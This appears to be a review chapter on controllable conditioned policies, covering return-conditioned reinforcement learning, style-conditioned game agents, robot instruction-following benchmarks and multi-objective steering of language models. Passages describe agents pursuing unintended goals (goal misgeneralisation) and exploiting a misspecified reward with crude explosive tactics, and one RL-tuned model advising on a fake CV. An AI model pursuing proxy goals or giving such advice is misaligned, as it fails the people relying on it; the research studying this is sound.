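A game character that should play at a chosen skill level can miss that level by earning too much as well as too little. In *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the gap between the requested and the earned return. They removed the best recordings from two datasets and requested a wide range of returns. The Decision Transformer often missed its target where the remaining data was sparse.

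Their own method, Doctor, checks each action before the agent takes it. It draws several targets close to the request and generates an action for each. A value estimator, trained alongside the policy, then predicts the return each action will lead to, and the agent takes the action whose prediction is nearest to the original request. If the request is 100 and the predictions are 80, 97 and 115, it takes the action with 97. If the request is higher than every prediction, it takes the action with the highest one.

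The check reduced the average gap from 26.2 to 16.2 for the cheetah and from 28.6 to 12.0 for the walker. For the hopper, the gap fell from 12.9 to 10.4, a change within the error ranges. Pei's team prove that the mismatch at a single step is at most the distance from the request to the nearest candidate's true value, plus twice the largest prediction error. Generating more candidates can reduce the distance but not the prediction error. Low requests can also be difficult to match. In three example runs in a maze, requests for 10, 40 and 80 produced returns of 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2.

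### What a high request needs from the data

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out when a policy can deliver the return that a user asks for. With unlimited recordings, a perfect learner and rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that

requested return − average return earned ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H².

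H is the number of steps in an episode, and α is the coverage, the share of episodes in the data that achieve the requested return from the same starting state. The largest probability that an action does not have its usual result is ε. The proof also assumes that the program lowers the target by each reward earned, as the Decision Transformer does.

In one example, an episode has ten steps, the agent can earn at most 10, and one action in a thousand goes differently from usual. If a tenth of the recordings achieve the requested return, the shortfall is at most 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2. If only one recording in a thousand achieves it, the limit rises to about 100, ten times the most the agent could earn, so the guarantee is useless. These limits are worst cases, and a real policy may do much better. For a request beyond the data, α, the share of recordings that achieve the requested return,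 is 0 and there is no guarantee.

If nothing is random, ε is 0, and the policy earns the requested return as long as some recordings earn it. The policy is the best possible only if the user requests the highest return achievable from the starting state. Users seldom know this number, and it can differ between starting states.

Coverage can be far too low even without randomness. In one of the team's examples, the agent in effect chooses between a rich room, where the right action earns a reward of 1, and a poor room, where it earns 0.5. The agent that made the recordings seldom chose the right action in the rich room. A total reward of 5 is therefore about 100 times more common after entering the poor room, and a policy that is asked for 5 tends to go there. Only totals above half the number of steps are possible in the rich room but not in the poor one. In episodes of 20 steps, at most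 one recording in ten billion has such a total.

The underlying problem is that the method learns from the returns of whole recordings. SCIQL, which estimates the value of individual actions, could join pieces of different recordings so that the fallen runner gets up and runs. Brandfonbrener et al. show that conditioning on returns can't join recordings this way in general, even with infinite data.

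### Why asking for more can select for luck

A high request can backfire even when the recordings contain the requested return. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives the example of a choice between three actions that are equally common in the data. One always earns 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. One gamble earns 1 half the time and loses 6 otherwise, an average of −2.5.

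Suppose there are 100 recordings of each action. A return of 1 occurs in all 100 recordings of the safe action and in 50 recordings of this gamble. A policy that is asked for 1 copies these 150 recordings, so it gambles a third of the time and earns

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17.

More data would not help, because the lost bets never appear among the recordings that earned 1.

The effect is worse when only a gamble can produce the requested return. Suppose a car can wait behind a slower one, which always gives a return of 5, or overtake on a blind bend. Overtaking gives a return of 10 one time in ten and −20 otherwise, an average of −17. All the recordings with a return of 10 show the car overtaking, so a policy conditioned on a return of 10 will overtake every time.

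Paster's team prove that a policy trained this way can reliably achieve a goal only if the goal doesn't depend on chance. Their method, ESPER, replaces each recording's return with an average over recordings of similar behaviour:

1. A network sorts the recordings into groups. It is rewarded when the group helps to predict the agent's actions, and penalised when the group helps to predict how the environment responds to them.
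2. The program labels each recording with the average return of its group.
3. The policy learns to predict actions from the state and this label.

The penalty discourages the network from grouping lucky gambles separately from unlucky ones. In the example with three actions, each action should get its own group, so the gamble that averages −2.5 is labelled −2.5 even when it yielded 1. Requesting 1 then produces only the safe action.

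In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the Decision Transformer won at most 57% of games and ESPER won 81%. Giving the Decision Transformer twenty times as much data did not improve its results. ESPER depends on a good model of how the environment responds, and its adversarial training can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

### A more favourable account

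Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, asks whether imitating successful recordings at least improves on the policy that made them. If every recording either succeeds or fails, the new policy is

π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s).

Here π₀ is the policy that made the recordings, Q(s, a) is its probability of success after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is its probability of success from state s. Actions that succeed more often than average become more common. Russo proves that this never lowers the success rate, even when outcomes are random.

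The improvement can be tiny. Suppose two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and π₀ chooses them equally often. The new policy chooses them 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, which raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Always choosing the better action would give 50.5%. Russo shows that the relative improvement, here 0.0001, equals a measure of how far the policy has moved from π₀. A designer can therefore tell, without running the new policy, that the method has achieved little.

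To apply this to returns, Russo rescales them to between 0 and 1, then counts each recording as a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. For the car behind a slower one, the returns of −20, 5 and 10 become 0, 0.83 and 1. The results below assume that each choice appears in half of the recordings.

| Policy | Waits | Overtakes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies all recordings | 50% | 50% | −6 |
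| Asked for a score of 10 | 0% | 100% | −17 |
| Imitates successes under Russo's labelling | 89% | 11% | 2.6 |
| Best possible | 100% | 0% | 5 |

The guarantee depends on this labelling. Many designers instead count a recording as a success if its return exceeds a threshold. Russo simulated 100 slot machines. One reliably pays about 0.9, and the other 99 pay 0.5 on average but often pay close to 0 or 1. With a moderately high threshold, the method favoured the reliable machine and worked better than with the labelling the guarantee requires. When the threshold was too high, the method favoured the volatile machines, and the new policy did worse than the old one.

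Russo's result is compatible with the earlier criticisms. Paster's and Brandfonbrener's teams asked whether the policy achieves what the user requests or the most that is possible, while Russo asks whether it outperforms the recordings. The guarantee is of limited use for steering because it covers one fixed definition of success, not a range of requests, and requires successes in the data. Apart from one bound for imperfectly trained policies, the analysis also does not account for the errors a network makes when it learns from limited data.

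### Guidance towards an unlikely action

Guidance strengthens a policy's response to its input, but it is unreliable when the requested action is one the policy would almost never take. *SAIL* (Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen et al., 2025) describes this problem in work on making robots move faster than in their demonstrations. The policy plans a short sequence of movements at a time and receives the end of the previous plan as a conditioning input, so that consecutive plans join smoothly. At high speed, the robot's arm strays from the plan, and the requested continuation no longer fits the arm's actual position.

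SAIL tested how a policy responds to requests outside the range of plans it generates on its own. The policy first generated 64 plans for one situation without any request. When one of these plans was used as the request, the new plans followed it. When the requested movements were delayed or shifted slightly in space, so that they lay outside the range of the 64 plans, the policy followed them poorly. SAIL therefore switches guidance off whenever the arm is too far from its planned position. At five times the demonstrated speed, success on five simulated tasks averaged 83% with the conditioning and 79% without it.

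Most of SAIL's speed comes from other changes, including a more accurate motor controller and slower movement during delicate steps. The full system worked up to four times as fast as the demonstrations in simulation and up to 3.2 times as fast on real robots. But moving faster also changes the physics of a task. In a simulated can-moving task, the robot sometimes threw the can out of the workspace at higher speeds.

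### An unfamiliar goal

An untrained value can be worse than no value. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TMRL*, trained a policy to reach goals in a maze and then gave it an unfamiliar goal in a larger one. When the agent was far from the goal, the policy moved it further away. A policy that received no goal moved much more randomly but was more likely to head in the right direction. Close to the goal, the policy that received the goal was more useful.

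Their remedy, context-smoothed pretraining, blurs the conditioning input during training:

c̃ = √ᾱ · c + √(1 − ᾱ) · noise.

The program varies ᾱ between 1, which leaves the input unchanged, and almost 0, which leaves only noise, and gives the policy the noise level as an input. With a little noise, the policy can't distinguish neighbouring goals, so it learns a mixture of the actions that suit them. With a lot of noise, it acts as if it had no goal. For an unfamiliar goal, a user can add enough noise for the policy to use actions it learned for similar goals.

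Hong's team then use trial and error on the new task to train another policy that chooses the amount of noise at each step. One robot had to put a sausage in a pot, but its original policy nearly always reached for a carrot. The trained system used a lot of noise while the robot reached for the sausage and less once the robot was holding it. On this and two other tasks with real robots, the success rate became nearly perfect within an hour of practice. A method that could choose only among the original policy's usual actions failed to learn any of the three tasks.

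Hong's team also tried adjusting the strength of guidance instead of the noise, and this worked much less well in simulation. Guidance still relies on the policy's response to the unfamiliar goal, and if that response is misleading, changing the guidance weight can't correct it. Blurring the goal with noise avoids this problem by making the policy follow the goal less closely, so the system needs rewards from the new task to find out which of the borrowed actions work. Some of those actions may be dangerous, and the team say the method needs a safeguard, such as a safety filter, before anyone can rely on it.

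## Unfamiliar situations and untrained combinations of styles

A user can also make a familiar request in an unfamiliar situation, or combine two familiar requests for the first time. The policy may then ignore the request, or follow it but lose the game, drop the cup or fall over. Capobianco and colleagues at Sony measured both kinds of failure in a character they trained in the video game *Horizon Forbidden West*.

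### Eighteen styles in one policy

The character, Aloy, fights animal-like machines with a spear, traps and six other weapons. Some ammunition puts a machine into a temporary state, such as burning or brittle with frost. A style might consist of using one weapon, doing damage while the machine is burning or removing parts of the machine. The Sony team wrote a reward for each style instead of collecting demonstrations. As in MultiGAIL, the total reward is a task reward plus a weighted sum of the style rewards. The task reward here is for damaging the enemy and staying alive.

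MultiGAIL and CARI draw all the weights at random for each episode. Sony's program does this in only 10% of training episodes. In 87%, it gives one style a random weight from its range and sets the others to zero. In the remaining 3%, it sets all 18 weights to zero.

At each update, the program also reuses each sampled step by recalculating its reward under four more random sets of weights. For example, if Aloy fires a burning arrow when the request is for traps, the shot earns no trap reward, but the program can still learn from it how valuable such a shot is when the request is for fire. SCIQL relabels recordings for a similar reason, but Sony's agent also keeps playing and collecting new experience.

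The team trained five policies and gave each one 20 requests: one for each of the 18 styles, one for no style, and one to avoid the weapon that the character otherwise prefers. For each request, each policy fought ten battles against each of 19 machines in each of three locations, for 57,000 battles in total. The style score is the share of damage done in the requested way or, for part removal, the share of the relevant parts removed. Every weapon style scored at least 0.98, with win rates from 88% to 99%. The electric shock style scored only 0.41, although the character won 99% of those battles.

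A low score may mean that a style is difficult, so the team also trained specialists in five of the styles.

| Style | Style score, shared policy | Style score, specialist | Win rate, shared policy | Win rate, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Traps | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Bolt blaster | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Electric shock | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
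| Removing canisters | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.65 |

In the first three rows, the shared policy performs almost as well as the specialists. The shock specialist follows its style more closely than the shared policy but loses far more battles, and the canister specialist does worse on both measures. The team suggest that practising other styles can help a policy explore and learn more useful features of the game.

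In ablations against the two most difficult machines, drawing all the weights independently lowered performance considerably, partly because the tests used one style at a time. More surprisingly, varying the active style's weight during training gave better results than always using the test weight. Reusing experience under other weights also helped. MultiGAIL's independent draws may do little harm with two or three styles, but they look like a poor choice for eighteen.

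When the request changed mid-battle, the character switched to the new weapon after an average of 3.5 decisions, or 0.7 seconds. Its win rate and style score after such switches were both close to 1.

### New enemies, two enemies and two styles

The team then tested the policies against three machines absent from training and against pairs of two of the toughest machines. Every training battle had involved a single enemy.

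| Opponent | Present in training | Style score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderjaw | Yes | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Specter Prime | Yes | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Stormbird | No | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Tremortusk | No | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Dreadwing | No | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Two Thunderjaws | Only singly | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Two Specter Primes | Only singly | 0.74 | 0.33 |

The policies handled the new machines well. One of them, the Dreadwing, can fly, which none of the training machines could do. But the new machines still obey the game's usual rules, and the policy receives the same kinds of information about them, such as their position, health and parts.

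Against two Thunderjaws, the style score fell only from 0.77 to 0.69, while the win rate fell from 0.75 to 0.23. If Aloy fought them one after the other, with full health each time, a win rate of 0.75 per battle would give her a 0.75² = 0.56 chance of beating both. Fighting them together is evidently much harder. A tester would need both measures to see that the policy largely kept its style but won far less often.

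The character can also fight well while following the requested style poorly, as it did with the shock style. In other battles, a style reward seems to have distracted it from winning. The character lost none of its 1,140 battles against the weakest machine, but 57 ran out of time. The Sony team think this happened because removing a part earned much more reward than depleting the machine's small amount of health, so the character kept chasing the machine, looking for the perfect shot.

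To test two styles at once, the team paired a weapon or traps with an element that they can produce. The requested weapon or traps did more damage than any alternative in 15 of the 16 pairs, and the requested element did so in 12. In all the other cases, the requested option ranked second.

Doing the most damage of any weapon is a fairly weak standard. The bolt blaster did nearly all the damage when the user asked only for it, but about 38% when the user also asked for frost, which was still the largest share. The frost reward counts damage from any weapon while the machine is brittle, so even these compatible requests compete. In battles with a single elemental style, the character often used one weapon to produce the state and then switched to a more powerful one, and it may have done the same here.

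The pairs were also partly familiar to the policies, which had practised with mixed requests in the tenth of training episodes where all 18 weights were random. However, the team calculate that training had almost no chance of producing a request with exactly two active styles.

Conflicting requests were not tested comparably. According to the Sony team, the agent favours whichever style earns more reward. A request that weights two weapons equally could therefore lead the agent to use only one, as can happen with any weighted sum when compromises earn little reward. The team also warn that control is reliable only when the weights are within the regions covered in training.

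### How far the results carry over to demonstrated styles

When asked to remove parts, the character removed about twice as many as it did under other styles. The reward counted destroyed parts as well as detached ones, so the policy learned to fire explosives that often removed several at once, whereas a skilled player might aim carefully at each component. The team call this a crude strategy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term goal misspecification for cases like this, where the goal a developer sets is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. A style score based on the same definition as the reward can't reveal the problem, because the policy did what the reward encouraged.

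Demonstrations could help here, because a discriminator trained on recordings of careful players might distinguish their aim from an explosion. In most other respects, a policy trained on demonstrations would probably do worse than Sony's. A hand-written reward can score any step under any style, so Sony's agent could practise every style against every machine. Recordings leave gaps. For example, they don't show a fallen runner whom the user has asked to run fast. A discriminator can score unfamiliar steps, but the recordings don't ensure that those scores are sensible.

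MultiGAIL is the closest case, because its policy is also trained in the game under changing weights, whereas a cloned policy is not. Sony's method of testing style and success separately therefore applies to demonstrated styles much better than its scores do.

### Retuning a robot's gait

A conditioning input can also help a policy work in unfamiliar situations. Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, trained a four-legged robot only on flat ground, where it can walk equally well with its body high or low and its feet lifted a little or a lot. Ordinary training would produce one of these gaits more or less arbitrarily. On other terrain the choice matters, because a low body fits under a bar and a high step clears a kerb.

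Their policy therefore takes eight numbers that describe the gait. Three set the timing of the feet, and the others set the stepping frequency, body height, body pitch, stance width and how high the feet swing. The reward is

r_task · exp(0.02 · r_aux),

where r_aux is a negative number that grows in size as the robot departs from the requested gait or moves roughly. If r_aux is −10, the robot keeps 82% of its task reward. Progress therefore always earns something, and the robot can't gain by falling early to escape the penalties.

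In demonstrations on a real robot, an operator used a remote control to raise the robot's steps for stairs, lower its body to crawl under a 22 cm bar and widen its stance before someone shoved it. No single gait suited every situation. Fast stepping worked for sprinting on slippery ground, where slow stepping failed, but stairs required slow, high steps.

Margolis and Agrawal report results from a simulated test with randomly placed platforms up to 16 cm high. Survival is the average share of a ten-second episode that the robot completed. The timing score measures how closely the feet followed the requested schedule for swinging through the air.

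| Gait | Survival, flat | Survival, platforms | Timing, flat | Timing, platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trotting (diagonal legs together) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Pacing (legs on the same side together) | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Pronking (all four legs together) | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Bounding (front legs, then back legs) | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Policy without a gait input | 1.00 | 0.83 | | |

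As with the two Thunderjaws, the policy kept following the request while its performance dropped. The right gait improved survival by only 0.05 over the policy without a gait input, and two of the four gaits did slightly worse than that policy. The operator has to know which gait to choose, and the method can help only if some gait that works on flat ground also works on the new terrain. Even on familiar ground, the policy without a gait input was better at sprinting and at turning while moving fast.

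### Rejecting a risky request

An operator could also request a movement that the robot can't perform safely. Li, Stanger-Jones and colleagues (2024), in *FLD*, developed a check that runs before the robot follows a new request. FLD stands for Fourier Latent Dynamics, a way of describing repetitive movements as combinations of waves. Each wave has a frequency f, an amplitude and an offset, which stay constant during a movement. Only its phase φ, the position within the cycle, changes:

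φ_{t+1} = φ_t + f · Δt.

A network that has learned this description can take a short piece of a movement and predict how it will continue. When the user supplies a new target movement, the program proceeds as follows:

1. It stores several successive pieces of the requested movement.
2. It encodes the oldest piece and predicts the rest from it.
3. It compares the prediction with the movement that the user actually requested.
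4. If the error is below a threshold based on the training data, the robot follows the request. Otherwise, it continues the last movement that passed the check.

Li's team tested this on a humanoid whose training data included jogging, running, turning and stepping in place. They changed the requested movement every 100 time steps. The controller followed the familiar movements closely but rejected a request for a spin kick, and the humanoid kept striding forwards. In another example, they gradually changed the wave settings from those for stepping in place to those for striding, and the humanoid's movement changed smoothly.

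The spin kick is only one example. The check detects unfamiliar movement rather than danger, so it could reject a harmless dance step with an unusual rhythm. It would also accept a request to stride forwards at the top of a staircase, because it checks only the requested movement, not the ground.

### Changed scenes and changed instructions

Researchers have tested whether policies for robots that take written instructions still succeed when the scene changes, and whether they still obey when the instruction changes. A policy can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

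*LIBERO-Plus* changes the scene, for example by moving the camera, the objects or the robot's starting position. In 2025 tests, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% to 59.7% when the camera moved and to 37.2% when the arm started in a different position. Newer policies are much more robust. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a total score of 84.6% for π0.5 on the same benchmark. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% for ABot-M0, which scored 96.8% on the original tasks and had no extra training for the changes.

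These scores don't show that the policies follow their instructions, because the scene usually still reveals the task. When *LIBERO-Plus* changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, found similar failures with policies from the same period. One policy made almost the same movements when they replaced its instruction with a meaningless string of letters. It also reached for a bottle of salad dressing that they had removed from the scene. A robot could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when one instruction combined the two tasks, which it had not been trained to do together.

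More recently, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (*Encoded but Not in Control*, 2026) kept each scene fixed and asked for another object that the robot could see and reach. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the robot went for each object.

| Setting | Policy | Requested object | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0 | 86.5 |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 96.5 |
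| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5 | 98.3 |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 96.3 |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8 | 80.8 |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 94.2 |

The robots usually picked up the original object successfully, so these are not failures of skill. Jiang's team trained simple classifiers on the networks' internal activity, and these could identify the requested object with high accuracy. The networks had therefore encoded the new instruction, but it had little influence on which object the robot chose.

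Training data can make the instruction more important. In Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, every training scene offers several plausible tasks. The team also measure obedience separately from success. If S is the share of trials in which the robot completes the requested task and D the share in which it completes a different one, the language-following rate is

L = S / (S + D).

The table gives the results for π0.5, the best of the policies trained on this data. The last column follows from the other two.

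| Test | Requested task completed (%) | Following rate (%) | Different task completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 62.8 | 87.6 | 8.9 |
| New combinations of familiar steps or objects | 46.7 | 81.5 | 10.6 |
| New examples of familiar kinds of object | 55.4 | 76.9 | 16.6 |
| New kinds of object | 26.4 | 44.1 | 33.5 |

The robot rarely did the wrong task with new combinations, but it often completed no task. With new kinds of objects, it completed a wrong task more often than the right one. The task-following rate excludes trials in which the robot completed nothing, so reaching for the wrong object and dropping it does not count against the policy.

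π0.5 did far better on familiar *MESA* tasks than in Jiang's test, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Jiang's scenes each had an original task that competed with the new instruction, while *MESA* avoids tying a scene to one task. The contrast fits the view that varied training data improves obedience, though it doesn't prove it.

Wilcox's team also let a general-purpose model, GPT-6.1-Sol, control a two-armed robot without training it on their data. On tasks familiar to the trained policies, it succeeded in 41.2% of trials and π0.5 in 68.7%. With new kinds of objects, it succeeded in 52.4% and π0.5 in 18.6%. The general-purpose model was clumsier, especially at passing objects between hands, but unfamiliar objects did not reduce its success rate.

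*InstructMove* (2026) shows that π0.5 can use a new description to find a different target. But when the instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene, the robot should have done nothing, and it often picked something up anyway.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A robot that skilfully picks up the wrong object resembles an agent with goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use this term in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* for an agent that keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent can no longer do anything useful. The defeats by two Thunderjaws are closer to a capability failure, since the character still fought in roughly the requested style.

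In their best-known example, the researchers trained an agent by rewarding it for reaching a coin in a platform game. The obstacles varied from level to level, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent avoided the obstacles as skilfully as before, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Running to the right had earned the same reward during training and was apparently easier to learn than seeking the coin.

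Another agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward was compatible with looking for either the colour or the shape, so the researchers could find out which the agent had learned only by putting the two on separate objects.

The meaning of a conditioning input can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose that in every recording the careful driver goes slowly and leaves wide gaps to other cars. The policy might learn that "careful" means driving slowly, leaving wide gaps, or both. All three produce the same driving on the familiar track, so the policy could score perfectly on every measure of controllability there. But when the car has to join fast traffic, driving slowly forces other cars to brake. A policy that had learned "slow" would stay on the road and respond to every change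 in the input, but it would become more dangerous as the user asked for more care.

No number of tests on the familiar track can reveal this. A tester needs scenes in which the plausible meanings of the input lead to different behaviour, such as a choice between driving fast with a wide gap and slowly with a narrow one. The tests also need repeating after the policy is retrained. Sony's five policies had the same rewards, but each favoured different weapons once a machine was burning or in another elemental state, because the request left that choice open.

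More varied training can help if it varies the right thing. Langosco's agents became much better at pursuing the coin when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training on such rare levels more often by selecting levels with high regret, which is the difference between the best possible reward and what the agent earned. If one level in a thousand has a misplaced coin worth 10, ignoring it lowers the average reward by only 0.01, but the regret on that level is 10, so these methods select it repeatedly. In simple grid worlds, agents trained this way were more robust to goal misgeneralisation than agents trained on randomly chosen levels, although the methods did not always find the policy with the smallest possible worst-case regret.

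*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether researchers can predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from how they trained it. It tests more than 100 training procedures, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments. For a policy that learns from demonstrations, the designer can also remove an ambiguity directly, for example by recording someone who drives fast but leaves plenty of room. The designer must first notice that the fast drivers in the existing recordings always leave little room.

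## Blending behaviours in language models and text-based agents

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The text so far is its state, the next token is its action, and the network gives every possible token a probability. The model is therefore a policy in the same sense as the racing car's. Researchers often treat the whole response y to a prompt x as one long action, whose probability is the product

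π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Fine-tuning, or training an already trained model further, can make high-reward responses more likely. The reward often comes from a reward model, a network trained on people's judgements to score responses for a quality such as helpfulness. A penalty usually limits how far the policy moves from the original model.

Such qualities can conflict. For example, a refusal is usually harmless but seldom helpful. To let the user set the balance, the designer adds a vector w with one weight for each quality and trains π(y | x, w). The weights can go into the prompt as text or determine how several sets of network parameters are mixed.

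### Weights in the prompt

Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, put the weights in the prompt. Each training step of their method, MO-ODPO, works as follows:

1. The program draws random weights that add up to 1 and rounds them to one decimal place.
2. It writes them in front of the prompt, for example as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2".
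3. The model writes two responses to this longer prompt, x′.
4. The reward models score both responses without seeing the weights. The program computes each response's weighted sum of scores and marks the higher one as preferred (y₊) and the other as rejected (y₋).
5. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

L = −log σ(β log[π(y₊ | x′) / π₀(y₊ | x′)] − β log[π(y₋ | x′) / π₀(y₋ | x′)]).

Here π₀ is the original model, β is a constant and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss starts at 0.69 and falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. This loss is called direct preference optimisation (DPO), and the method is "online" because the model generates new responses throughout training.

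Suppose one response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and a second scores 0.3 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.5 on helpfulness, the weighted sums are 0.55 and 0.60, so the second response is preferred. With a weight of 0.6, they are 0.62 and 0.54, so the first is preferred. Raising the weight from 0.6 to 1 changes nothing for this pair, because the loss depends only on which response has the higher sum. The model can still learn to change gradually with the weight, because the preference switches at different weights for other pairs. But a weighted sum may still favour the extremes when the available compromises are poor.

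Gupta's team tested MO-ODPO on producing helpful, harmless answers and comprehensive, factually supported summaries. They ran each model at 11 settings, from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and plotted the average scores as a trade-off curve. MO-ODPO had a better curve than three of the four alternatives, including one that used the same prompts with ordinary reinforcement learning. The fourth alternative mixed the parameters of two models, each trained by online DPO on one quality. Its curve was wider and reached the highest score on each single quality, but its trade-offs between the two were worse because each model did poorly on the quality it wasn't trained on.

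In a separate test, a language model compared 1,000 responses from MO-ODPO with those from each alternative. The two objectives were weighted 0.8 and 0.2, or the reverse. MO-ODPO won 3% to 15% more often. When a prompt asked how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller, the MO-ODPO model with a helpfulness weight of 0.8 advised against it and explained the risks. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning gave advice on a fake CV at the same weight.

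The results depended a good deal on how the program draws the weights. It uses a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter favours extreme weights when it is below 1 and nearly equal weights when it is above 1. For answers, too many extreme weights produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. For summaries, too many nearly equal weights produced a model that responded in much the same way at every setting. The best values were 1.0 for answers and 0.7 for summaries, so a designer probably has to tune the parameter for each task.

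The trade-off curves show that the settings are spread out and that the results are good, but they don't give an error for each requested weight. Rounding also leaves only 11 possible settings for two qualities, and the tests used those same 11, so they don't measure performance at untrained values. Gupta's team acknowledges that the weights can guide the outcome but not guarantee it.

### Weights on the parameters

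A year earlier, Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditioned Language Policy*, had used the weights to mix parameters. Their method, Conditional Language Policy (CLP), keeps one copy of some or all of the network's parameters for each reward. For two rewards, the model that answers the user has the parameters

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂.

The program can write the reward weights in the prompt as well as using them to mix the copies. During training, it draws new weights, mixes the copies, generates responses with the mixed model and updates the copies to increase the weighted reward. An earlier method, Rewarded Soups, instead trains a separate model for each reward and mixes them only after training.

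In summarisation tests, both CLP and a model given the reward weights only in its prompt mostly achieved better trade-offs than Rewarded Soups. CLP's results were spread more evenly than the prompted model's, which were bunched together. With three rewards, Rewarded Soups did better at the extreme settings, where it amounts to a model specialised in one reward, but full CLP did better at all the settings in between. Copying only the attention layers worked nearly as well as copying the whole network and needed about 20% of the extra memory. Copying only the final layer gave the user much less control.

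The prompted model may have needed more training, since it became steerable after about 60,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for CLP. MO-ODPO's curve was also narrow after one pass through the data and widened considerably with further training. Gupta's team object that mixing parameters for every query takes a lot of computation when each user wants different weights. The objection is fair for a service with many users, but less so for a user who sets the weights once. Gupta's team didn't test MO-ODPO against CLP, so their results don't show which approach gives more control.

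### Why the input and the reward must change together

A newer method greatly reduces the resources that parameter mixing needs. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, leave the original model unchanged and train one adapter, a small set of corrections to the network's parameters, for each objective. For a model with 9 billion parameters, two adapters add 13.2 million. As in CLP, the weights the user gives the objectives determine both the mixture of adapters that generates the responses and the reward that training maximises.

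Karouzos and Aletras then fixed one or both of these roles at equal weights during training. They tested every version at the same 11 settings and measured its range, the difference between its highest and lowest average score. The table gives results for helpful and harmless answers.

| What the weights change during training | Range in helpfulness | Range in harmlessness | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
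| Adapter mixture and reward | 1.93 | 1.98 | 0.874 |
| Adapter mixture only | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.814 |
| Reward only | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.796 |
| Neither | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.820 |
| Text of the prompt and reward | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.776 |

Changing only the mixture or only the reward gives the user hardly more control than changing neither. If only the mixture changes, the same balanced behaviour earns the most reward at every setting, and if only the reward changes, the policy receives no information about which balance the current reward favours. MultiGAIL's weights likewise go into both the policy and the reward.

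Putting the weights in the prompt gave less than a fifth of the full method's range with the same number of training responses. It also produced more reversals, where raising an objective's weight lowers its score. Prompting had three reversals for helpfulness and two for harmlessness, while the adapters had one for helpfulness and none for harmlessness.

A wider range isn't always better. On maths problems with formatting instructions, a method that switches between adapters had an accuracy range of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for mixed adapters. The extra range came from settings with low accuracy, and switching had a lower hypervolume than mixing.

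Scores for a single request can also follow a different pattern from the average. For a question about manipulative marketing, the harmlessness score of the model's answer fell from 10.6 to 5.8 as the weight on helpfulness rose from 0 to 0.5, then rose to 7.8 at a weight of 1. The average changed almost steadily, but for this question a weight of 0.5 produced the most harmful of the three answers.

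### Asking for a result instead of a priority

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, try to make the weights mean something more definite. Their method, MOC, writes them in the prompt and maximises the weighted reward, but it also penalises

max(0, MSE(R, w) − φ),

where R is the vector of average rewards, MSE is its mean squared difference from the weights and φ is a tolerance. The weights thus become targets, much like UBCL's. If the weights are (0.7, 0.3) and the rewards are (0.7, 0.5), the mean squared difference is 0.02, all of it because the second reward is too high. That makes sense for humour, where a user may want only a little. It makes less sense for harmlessness, since few users would object to an answer for being safer than they had asked.

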